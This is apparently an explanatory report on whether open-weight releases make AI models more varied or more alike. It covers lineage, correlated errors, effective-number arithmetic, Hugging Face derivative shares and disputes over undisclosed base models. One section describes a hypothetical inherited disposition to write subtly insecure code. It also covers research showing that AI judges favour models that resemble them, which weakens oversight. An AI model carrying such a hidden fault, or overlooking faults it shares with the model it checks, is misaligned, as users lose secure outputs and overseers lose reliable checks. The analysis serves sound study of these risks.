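# Whether open-weight releases diversify or homogenize the population of AI models

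## What counts as an independent line of models, and how correlation is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Meta, with its Llama models, and the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which other people have adapted widely. The updated text of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

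People disagree about whether open-weight releases make the world's AI more varied or less. In July 2026, NVIDIA, Amazon and other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter defending open weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 235 companies in all. They argued, among other things, that a world relying on a few closed models has a few single points of failure. The opposing worry draws on farming, where one pathogen can destroy a field planted with a single variety. Researchers call a group of AI models a monoculture when the models are so alike that they tend to fail together. Thousands of models descended from a handful of originals might be a monoculture, even if many different people own them.

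### How developers make a model, and how others remake it

Training starts from random weights. Software feeds the network a large body of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This whole process is called a pretraining run, and it produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations or by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards better answers. This later stage, called post-training, gives the model its tone and its refusals, and often some special skills.

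Someone who already has a model's weights can skip most of this. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, such as legal documents or Japanese text. Even extensive fine-tuning can leave a model's origin detectable. Llemma is Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of Llama 2's original training budget, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) could still detect from the weights that the two were related. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and mostly preserves the model's behaviour. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, so the models need matching structures and normally a common base.

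Distillation, by contrast, passes on a model's outputs. A developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can start from random weights or from an existing base model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes an example of the latter, in which DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to train Qwen and Llama models.

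A model is a derivative of another if someone made it by altering the other's weights, and a lineage is all the models whose weights descend from one pretraining run. The Qwen model that learned from R1 therefore belongs to the Qwen lineage, although some of its behaviour came from DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues likewise count two models as independent if each began from its own random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition works well for ancestry, but it does not settle whether the two models will fail on different occasions, which anyone relying on diversity for protection needs to know.

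### What an open release contains

"Open" usually refers only to a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define an open model as one whose weights are widely available, even if its data and code are not released. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) observes that most models marketed as "open source" come with the final weights only. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* is stricter and requires open-source weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the data. The developer of a fully open model goes further and publishes the training data itself, the training code, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

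Recipients who have just the weights can only extend an existing lineage. If they also have the training data and code, they can start a new lineage by repeating the full pretraining run from new random weights.

### Two opposed claims

Kapoor and colleagues list reducing monoculture among the benefits of open models. They argue that large general-purpose models serve as infrastructure, so many applications depend on the same one. They compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became a worldwide security problem because so many computers used chips of the same designs. They suggest that open models "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior" because people can customise them more deeply than closed ones, but they offer no measurements to support this. Their case is stronger for a related benefit, that open weights let more people decide what a model should and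 should not do.

The opposing claim, which is older, is that deployed systems that share components such as training data or an underlying model will tend to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) called this the component-sharing hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person*. To test it, they divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail a person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are unrelated, both should fail the same person 1 percent of the time. If both actually fail the same person 4 percent of the time, the ratio is 4.

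The results for shared data mostly supported the researchers' prediction. They trained simple classifiers on credit and census records, either giving every classifier the same examples or giving each its own examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally raised the ratio but hardly changed the individual error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The results for shared models were mixed. In an image task, classifiers trained from scratch failed together more than classifiers built on a common pretrained model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In both images and text, the ratio was higher when they froze the common model and trained only a thin layer on top than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

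This last result gives Kapoor and colleagues some support, since deeper customisation went with less shared failure. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks because the classifiers trained from scratch all learned from one narrow collection of celebrity photographs. They shared training data despite having no common ancestor, and Bommasani and colleagues suspected that this explained the finding. The image result may not apply to a modern developer who pretrains on a broad sweep of the web.

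### Why a better shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Both claims concern failures, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a commercial algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

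Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator. If both firms use it, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get the evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Under several standard assumptions about ranking errors, when two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of either is better on average than its second choice. The second firm therefore does better with an independent evaluator.

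If the algorithm improves just enough for its accuracy to outweigh that loss, each firm gains by adopting it, whatever the other does. But when a firm using the algorithm picks first, it hires a better candidate and leaves a poorer pool for the other firm, and neither firm considers that harm to the other. When both adopt the algorithm, the two people they hire are together worth less than the two they would have hired with separate, less accurate evaluators.

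The losses in the worked examples are small. One is about 4 percent of the total value, and in another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of a possible 0.552. Under one well-known model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved that firms acting selfishly always get at least half of the best achievable total, provided that candidates have non-negative value and rankings are more likely right than wrong about any pair. They find this reassuring, but the guarantee still allows a loss of up to half.

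A company deciding whether to adapt the best available open base or pay for its own pretraining run faces a similar choice. The theorem applies here only by analogy, because model developers do not draw from one pool of candidates. But the incentive is similar, since each developer can be right to choose the common base even when the population loses diversity that no single developer would pay to keep.

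### Why the question matters for misaligned AI

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The concern here is with dispositions, meaning stable tendencies in how a model behaves, such as what it refuses or prefers. Suppose a widely used base model tends to write subtly insecure code in certain circumstances. Its derivatives would keep this fault unless their makers happened to train it away, so the same fault could affect a hospital, a bank and a government office at the same time. The original developer could not recall the copies because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, nobody can revoke weights once they are public. Users could remove the fault by altering the weights, but only if they knew about it.

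The second difficulty is oversight, because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and a checker that shares the other model's fault is of little use. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41).

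These were ordinary marking errors on exam questions, and the experiment provides no evidence of misaligned models covering for one another. Such errors don't require collusion, because a judge that would have made the same mistake has no basis for marking it wrong.

A checker from a different developer won't necessarily have different faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even models that appear independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

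### The effective number of models

A single figure can express how much protection a set of models gives. Let N be the number of models and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that one model's error tells nothing about another's and 1 means that they always fail together. Then

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the effective number of models from the variance of their average error. If N models err independently, this variance is v/N, where v is the variance for one model. If the errors of every pair of models have correlation r, it rises to v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The effective number is the number of fully independent models whose average error would have the same variance.

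For ten models, the formula gives an effective number of 10/1 = 10 when r = 0, 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 when r = 0.5, and 10/10 = 1 when r = 1. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so adding more models helps very little once r is well above zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI judges.

| Correlation r | Effective number, 10 models | Effective number, 100 models | Ceiling |
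|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models, drawn from seven families, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

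The formula is exact when every pair of models has the same correlation. In real populations, some models are closely related and others barely related, so the average correlation over all pairs is used instead. Suppose ten models are split evenly between two lineages, models in the same lineage always fail together, and the two lineages fail independently. The average correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 2, which matches the number of independent lineages. If nine of the ten models belong to one lineage, the average rises to 0.8 and the effective number falls to 1.2, so a second lineage that few people use adds little protection to the population.

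The effective number describes how much an average of models varies, not the chance that all of them fail at once, which is often the main concern. If two models each fail 10 percent of the time, they fail together 1 percent of the time if their failures are independent and 5.5 percent of the time if r = 0.5. For larger groups, the individual failure rates and r are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together.

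### Where the correlation comes from

The formula needs a value for r, and r is harder to pin down than the arithmetic suggests. Accurate models agree a good deal by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues build on a measure that subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

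(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

An observed agreement of 91 percent would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals r. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, using only questions that both get wrong.

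Even unrelated models can make correlated errors, because they all tend to miss the hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large sets of test results and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so the result depended on which models were in the sample. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished, because any question those models all got wrong counted as hard. It returned as they added other developers' models. Kohli instead estimated difficulty from disagreement among human annotators, and found that it explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved on the main dataset.

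Models can fail together because a question is hard or because they share an ancestor. Raw correlation doesn't separate these causes, but it is the relevant measure for someone relying on several models for safety, since a joint failure does the same damage either way. Finding out whether open-weight releases cause joint failures requires comparing related and unrelated models of similar accuracy on the same questions.

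Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate two causes of shared error. Some errors come from the data. If a training set contains no examples of a rare group of people, every model trained on it may get that group wrong, and repeating the training won't help. Other errors come from random choices within a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices, so repeating the run with a new seed gives another chance to avoid those errors. The theorems are about simple classifiers and do not establish which kind of error dominates in language models. They do imply that a second pretraining run on the same data could remove some shared failures but not others.

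### Control, use and failure

Arguments about diversity often go wrong because the word can refer to who controls a model, what people use it for, or how it fails. If a hospital and a bank each download Qwen and fine-tune it on their own records, control becomes more diverse because neither depends on Alibaba to keep a service running. Use becomes more diverse too, but the same malicious prompt may still work on both models. Conversely, if one company trains two models from separate random weights on different data and offers both for the same work, control and use are concentrated, but the models may fail differently.

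The companies that signed the July 2026 letter have a strong argument about control. If one provider closes, raises its prices or withdraws a model, anyone who holds their own weights can carry on. "Single point of failure" describes that situation well, but it fits less well when the flaw is in the weights themselves, because every copy has the same flaw.

### Diversity compared with what?

Whether open releases have made models more diverse depends on what would have happened without those releases, which even a perfect measurement of today's models would not show. Discussions of misuse face the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers should assess the risk of open models against a stated alternative, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the added risk compared with closed models remains unclear.

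Whether an open release appears to increase or reduce diversity can depend on what organisations would have used without it, as an invented example shows. Take ten organisations, and assume again that models from one pretraining run always fail together and that models from different runs are unrelated. Without open weights, the ten might rent from two closed providers, five from each, for an effective number of 2. If six of them then switch to an open base, three from each provider, the effective number rises to about 2.3. But suppose that without open weights all ten would have trained their own models, for an effective number of 10. If six of them instead adapt the open base and four still train their own, the effective number falls to 2.5.

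For most users, the realistic alternative to open weights is renting from a closed provider. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of the Llama 2 models at about $6 million in early 2024 prices, and few of the people who publish adaptations could have spent that. For large companies and governments, training their own model is a more realistic alternative. The letter that NVIDIA and others signed lists building on advanced models "without training one from scratch" as a benefit, which it plainly is for a small firm. But when an organisation that could have afforded a pretraining run builds on someone else's weights instead, there is one fewer independent lineage. The effect on diversity therefore depends more on how many such organisations there are, and how many of them start from someone else's weights, than on the total number of derivatives.

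## From Llama to Qwen: the family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has the best public evidence of whose weights developers build on. It hosted more than 3 million models by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (ifeng Tech [凤凰网科技], 2026). People who adapt language models mostly started with models from the French company Mistral at the end of 2023, favoured Meta's Llama in the second half of 2024, and had moved to Alibaba's Qwen by 2025.

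### Building family trees from tags

People who upload an adapted model to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the model they started from and label it a fine-tune, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that runs on top of an unchanged base model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each tagged model to its parent.

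IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family of 147 models over five generations. The base model has eighteen children, thirteen of them quantized copies and five fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes have children. Some lines elsewhere on Hugging Face reach nearly 40 generations, but many families are wide and shallow. Among fine-tunes, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-child pairs and nearly 120 million sibling pairs. The second number can be so much larger only because some parents have a great many children (500 children make 124,750 sibling pairs).

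The trees are incomplete. If an uploader leaves out the tag, a derivative looks like a new base. Companies that adapt a model for their own use may also never upload it, and it appears in the trees only if they do. For example, BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories on a domestic open base, as People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) reported in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*.

Different sizes of a model also start separate trees, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as unrelated. This is the right way to count lineages if Alibaba trained each size from its own random weights, though Laufer and colleagues list it as a limitation.

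### Resemblance in metadata and in behaviour

Laufer and colleagues also asked how similar related models are. They treated each model's metadata, a block of text that gives its licence, languages, task and other tags, as its DNA. They scored pairs of models from 0 to 1 by how much the terms in their metadata overlapped, giving rare terms more weight.

As expected, models in the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random did. More surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If fine-tuning changed traits at random, a model would be closer to its parent, because one round of changes separates it from its parent and two separate it from its sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes tend to run in the same direction. Derivatives often drop languages other than English, switch to a more permissive licence (sometimes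 against the terms of the parent's) and come with shorter documentation.

Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models and did not run them, so their results don't show that fine-tuning makes models behave alike. The metadata includes the tag that names the parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. This may explain part of why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Software may explain more of it, since about 30 percent of derivatives have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a tool that fills in the same fields for thousands of users will make their models' descriptions look alike. Laufer and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared the documentation itself, but templates affect that text too.

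Models can also have different metadata but identical behaviour, as when someone copies a model and changes its licence but not its weights. Two siblings with the same tags could differ completely in what they refuse to do. The trees are good evidence of descent, but only tests of the models' outputs can establish whether related models fail on the same inputs.

### Three default bases in three years

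Hugging Face hosts far more than chatbots. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot detected explicit images. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) therefore used a narrower sample. It tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models released since ChatGPT and counted the derivatives whose tags list one of these as the parent. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Such copies are especially common for small, popular models and would have inflated the count of fine-tunes.

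Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57 percent in December 2023. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share reached 44 percent in August. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent by February 2026, when Llama's was down to 11 percent.

Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's popularity to its permissive licence and its range of sizes. Qwen2.5 came in at least seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Its licence mattered too. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) points out that Qwen's usual licence lets people modify and sell the model freely, whereas Llama 4's requires derivatives to carry "Llama" in their names. Quality probably also mattered, since the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on public rankings in late 2024. Lambert and Brand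 argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption because people choose the best model by default.

Borrowing between countries has also reversed direction. Many Chinese developers first built on Llama and its design, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By September 2025, 63 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to a Stanford figure reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

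Alibaba, which develops Qwen, now accounts for nearly all of that Chinese lead. Lambert and Brand put the combined share of Chinese developers at 70 percent in February 2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others made up only about 1 percentage point of it. DeepSeek's models account for 47 percent of downloads among tracked models with more than 250 billion weights, but few people have the hardware to fine-tune a model of that size.

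### What Hugging Face's own counts include

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Google's models had 82,506. By the autumn report, the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to ifeng Tech, which fits the 180 to 210 new derivatives a day that Hugging Face had observed earlier in the year.

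Qwen's lead looks smaller in these figures than in Lambert and Brand's, partly because the two sets measure different things. Hugging Face's totals cover all uploads to date, including derivatives from the years when Llama or Mistral led, while Lambert and Brand's percentages cover new uploads in a single month. The totals also seem to include more kinds of model. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all Meta's models together, so about 26,000 of Meta's derivatives must come from models other than Llama.

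Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high. In the same week as Hugging Face's report, the company claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert, who has worked more than most on these measurements, called all of them "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). The ranking of suppliers is more reliable than any single count.

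It is also hard to decide which developer to credit for a derivative. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run and fine-tune. Many of these are Qwen models. A fine-tune that names Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model as its parent counts towards Unsloth, although its weights come from Alibaba.

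The same problem affects the largest study of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share to unaffiliated developers, community organisations and, in 2025, Chinese companies. They also warned that DeepSeek and Qwen might bring a new consolidation. The rise of unaffiliated developers means that more people control the models in use, but it is much weaker evidence of more varied lineages, because many of those developers may be distributing altered copies of a big company's weights.

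Hugging Face found that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. But the count includes quantized copies, conversions to other file formats and versions adjusted for particular chips, as well as fine-tunes. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in this period, many of them tuned to their own hardware. AMD uploaded many very large converted models but no original one of that size. Such conversions help sell chips, so they are weak evidence that a company has given up a pretraining run it would otherwise have paid for. A fine-tune that an American developer offers as its main product would be better evidence, but the published figure does not separate such fine-tunes from conversions.

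### How many suppliers the shares amount to

Shares like these can be converted into an effective number of suppliers. Assume that all models adapted from one supplier's bases fail together and that models from different suppliers fail independently. The average correlation between two models is then the chance that they share a supplier, which in a large population is the sum of the squared shares. The effective number is one divided by this sum. For February 2026, Qwen and Llama alone give

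1 / (0.69² + 0.11²) = 1 / 0.488 ≈ 2.05

This is a ceiling, because the suppliers of the other 20 percent can only add to the sum. They make little difference, because the effective number would be 1.9 even if one supplier held the whole 20 percent.

The choice of month makes a much larger difference. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand warn that the release may have exaggerated Qwen's lead in that month's downloads. It may also have exaggerated Qwen's lead in derivatives. They describe the period from May 2025 to March 2026 as fairly stable, with Qwen at 40 percent or more and Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10 percent each. Shares of 40, 10 and 10 percent would put the ceiling at 5.6.

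OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, records how many tokens each model handles. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most used open models each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1 percent of these tokens and those of the phone maker Xiaomi handled 27.2 percent. These two shares alone mean that the effective number of developers, calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares, was at most 5.9.

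| Measure | Date | Known shares | Ceiling on effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives | December 2023 | Mistral 57% | 3.1 |
| New derivatives | August 2024 | Llama 44% | 5.2 |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% | 2.05 |
| Downloads from nine major developers | February 2026 | Qwen 68% | 2.1 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June 2025 | DeepSeek 75.6% | 1.7 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | 5.9 |

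The ceilings are only upper limits on the effective number, and they overstate it most in the rows that list one supplier. Still, the table gives some support to the view that use is more evenly spread than derivatives or downloads, as it was at the start of 2026. But in June 2025, DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter was larger than Qwen's share of derivatives in any month that Lambert and Brand single out. The leader on OpenRouter changes quickly, so the site can look concentrated or diverse depending on the season.

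Neither measure is obviously the right one. According to Tencent Technology, 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of the models receive 99.2 percent of downloads. Counting derivatives therefore gives abandoned experiments almost the same weight as popular products. OpenRouter's figures reflect actual use, but they miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines, as a hospital with confidential records might. Data on which base models people download and adapt may be more useful than OpenRouter traffic for judging how a flaw could affect such users.

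### One supplier, many pretraining runs

The calculation treats all Qwen models as one, but Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models, and the Qwen3 series alone has 66. The number of pretraining runs is much smaller, because one run can yield many of these models, but it is still well above one. No single size dominates downloads. In Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded models in May 2026, the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights had 175, 89 and 134 million downloads respectively, and Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million.

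If Qwen's 69 percent came in equal parts from ten separate runs that failed independently, Qwen's contribution to the sum would fall from 0.476 to 0.048, and the ceiling would rise from 2.05 to about 17. Supplier share can therefore greatly overstate how many models share weights.

Those runs are probably not fully independent, though, because Alibaba's teams likely reuse much of the same training text, filters and post-training methods from one size to the next. If models from two different Qwen runs had a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling would be only about 3.7, and with a correlation of 0.2 it would be 6.9. How much protection a company's separate runs provide therefore depends on how much shared data and methods make models fail together, which can't be determined from counts of derivatives.

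Counting models by supplier can also miss shared weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, has almost 25 million downloads. A count that traces each model only to its immediate parent would credit this model's derivatives to DeepSeek instead of Alibaba.

### Who pretrains open models in late 2026

More developers now pretrain their own open models, even as derivatives have concentrated on Qwen. In the Harvard lecture, Lambert lists the most important open-weight models of each year. Those from 2023 and 2024 came from three developers (Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek), and those from 2025 and 2026 came from six (DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Chinese startups MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). The list is one expert's selection rather than a full count, but newer releases suggest the same growth. ifeng Tech names Thinking Machines, Mistral,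 Meta, Nvidia and Reflection as Western developers that released notable open models in autumn 2026.

A new model name does not prove there was a new pretraining run. The evidence for the main families varies in strength.

| Developer | Recent open model | Evidence of separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling, 952 billion weights | Hugging Face lists it among original US models |
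| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3, up to 561 billion weights | Same list |
| Arcee AI (US) | Trinity-Large | Same list |
| Ai2 (US) | Olmo 3 | Ai2 publishes the training data and code |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Larger than any other open model, with its own design |
| Meituan (China) | LongCat-2.5 | Meituan trained the previous generation entirely on Chinese chips |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi (China), Mistral (France) | Qwen3.8, DeepSeek V4.1, GLM-5.3 and others | Each company pretrained earlier models itself |

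The list of original American models comes from Hugging Face's August report, as reported by Tencent Technology, and contrasts them with large models that were not trained from scratch. The list is especially useful in Nvidia's case, because the company also publishes many converted copies of other developers' models.

The size and design of Moonshot's model suggest that it was not built from another company's weights. Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a developer cannot produce the largest open model by fine-tuning a smaller one. Developers can enlarge an existing model in other ways, so size alone is not proof. But People's Daily reports that Moonshot also redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another. That change makes it harder to reuse another company's weights.

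The last row of the table is weaker because a company that has pretrained before can probably do it again, but could also save money by starting from someone else's base. The table omits Reflection and Meta because a release announcement is not enough to establish how they made their new models. Documentation seldom shows this conclusively either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Exceptions outside that group include Ai2's Olmo and a Swiss national model from a public consortium, which published the model's weights, data and training code.

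Most of these newer families have few users compared with Qwen. Lambert and Brand put the combined downloads of all the newer American developers, led by Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM, at about 56 million between August 2025 and March 2026. Qwen's total since late 2023 was 942 million. Families with so few users hardly raise the effective number, however independent they are.

Rarely used lineages are still valuable as replacements. If someone discovered a serious flaw in Qwen, its users would need a base without the flaw, and a rarely used lineage could serve as well as a popular one. People who rent models could switch quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2 percent of the tokens in OpenRouter's figures. Organisations that had fine-tuned Qwen on their own data would take longer, because they would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base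 and retest the result.

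## Rakuten AI 3.0, HUMAIN M3 and Solar Open: telling a new model from an adapted one

The family trees on Hugging Face rely on developers to name the model they started from. In 2026, several companies launched prominent models without at first naming the models they were based on, and a critic wrongly accused another company of hiding that its model was adapted from an existing one. Both kinds of error distort counts of independent lineages, but comparing the models' weights can correct many of them.

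### Three models and their bases

On 17 March 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, developed with government support. In the announcement, Rakuten (2026) described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and credited "the best from the open source community", but did not name a base model. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that within hours, developers found the model type "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file that came with the weights. The number of layers (61) and the width of each layer (7,168) also matched DeepSeek-V3, according to Kocpc. Rakuten's model card (2026) lists 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, the same figures that Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3* documentation gives for DeepSeek's model.

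These matches do not prove that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights. A configuration file tells software how to assemble the network before loading the weights, so a model trained from scratch with DeepSeek's design could have the same label and dimensions. Thinking Machines, for example, took part of Inkling's design from DeepSeek-V3, yet Hugging Face lists Inkling among original American models. Huxiu sometimes confuses a shared design with shared weights. It treats a model from India's Sarvam AI as an adapted DeepSeek model because the model uses DeepSeek's attention design and reinforcement learning method, but a company can copy both without copying any weights.

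Rakuten's later conduct is stronger evidence. According to Huxiu, the company removed DeepSeek's licence file from its upload, then added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after users objected. Rakuten AI 3.0 is therefore very probably a DeepSeek derivative. Comparing the two models' public weights could settle the question.

HUMAIN M3 is more clearly an adapted model. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented it on 2 September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, the same numbers as MiniMax M3. According to Huxiu, Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built its model on MiniMax's. HUMAIN's formal announcement on 3 September also named the base model, and Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) identifies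 MiniMax as the source. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that HUMAIN said it had further pretrained the model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

HUMAIN M3 belongs to the MiniMax lineage because "further pretraining" starts from existing weights. Accounts differ on who did the work. *MiniMax M3模型打造！沙特人工智能公司推出中企开发的阿拉伯语大模型* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina, reports that HUMAIN commissioned a Chinese company to develop the model. Who did the work affects who has the expertise to maintain the model, but not its lineage.

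Cursor, which makes AI coding software, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Developers spotted the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in responses from its API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Cursor then acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, under a licensing arrangement through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and Moonshot publicly congratulated it. An API returns a model's answers but not its weights, so outsiders would have found it much harder to identify the base model without that identifier.

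### The Solar Open dispute

South Korea is funding a contest to develop domestic foundation models (large general-purpose models), which entrants must train from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry looks for random starting weights and a fully traceable training history. The Korean company Upstage entered Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Ko cited a 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

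LayerNorm steps rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a stable range. Each step has a list of scale factors, 4,096 of them in these two models. Every factor normally starts at 1, and after training nearly all are still positive. Ko compared the lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point the same way:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

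Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Lists of positive numbers of similar size score highly even if their patterns have nothing in common. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises where (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99. The Pearson correlation corrects for this by subtracting each list's average first, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), with a score of −1.

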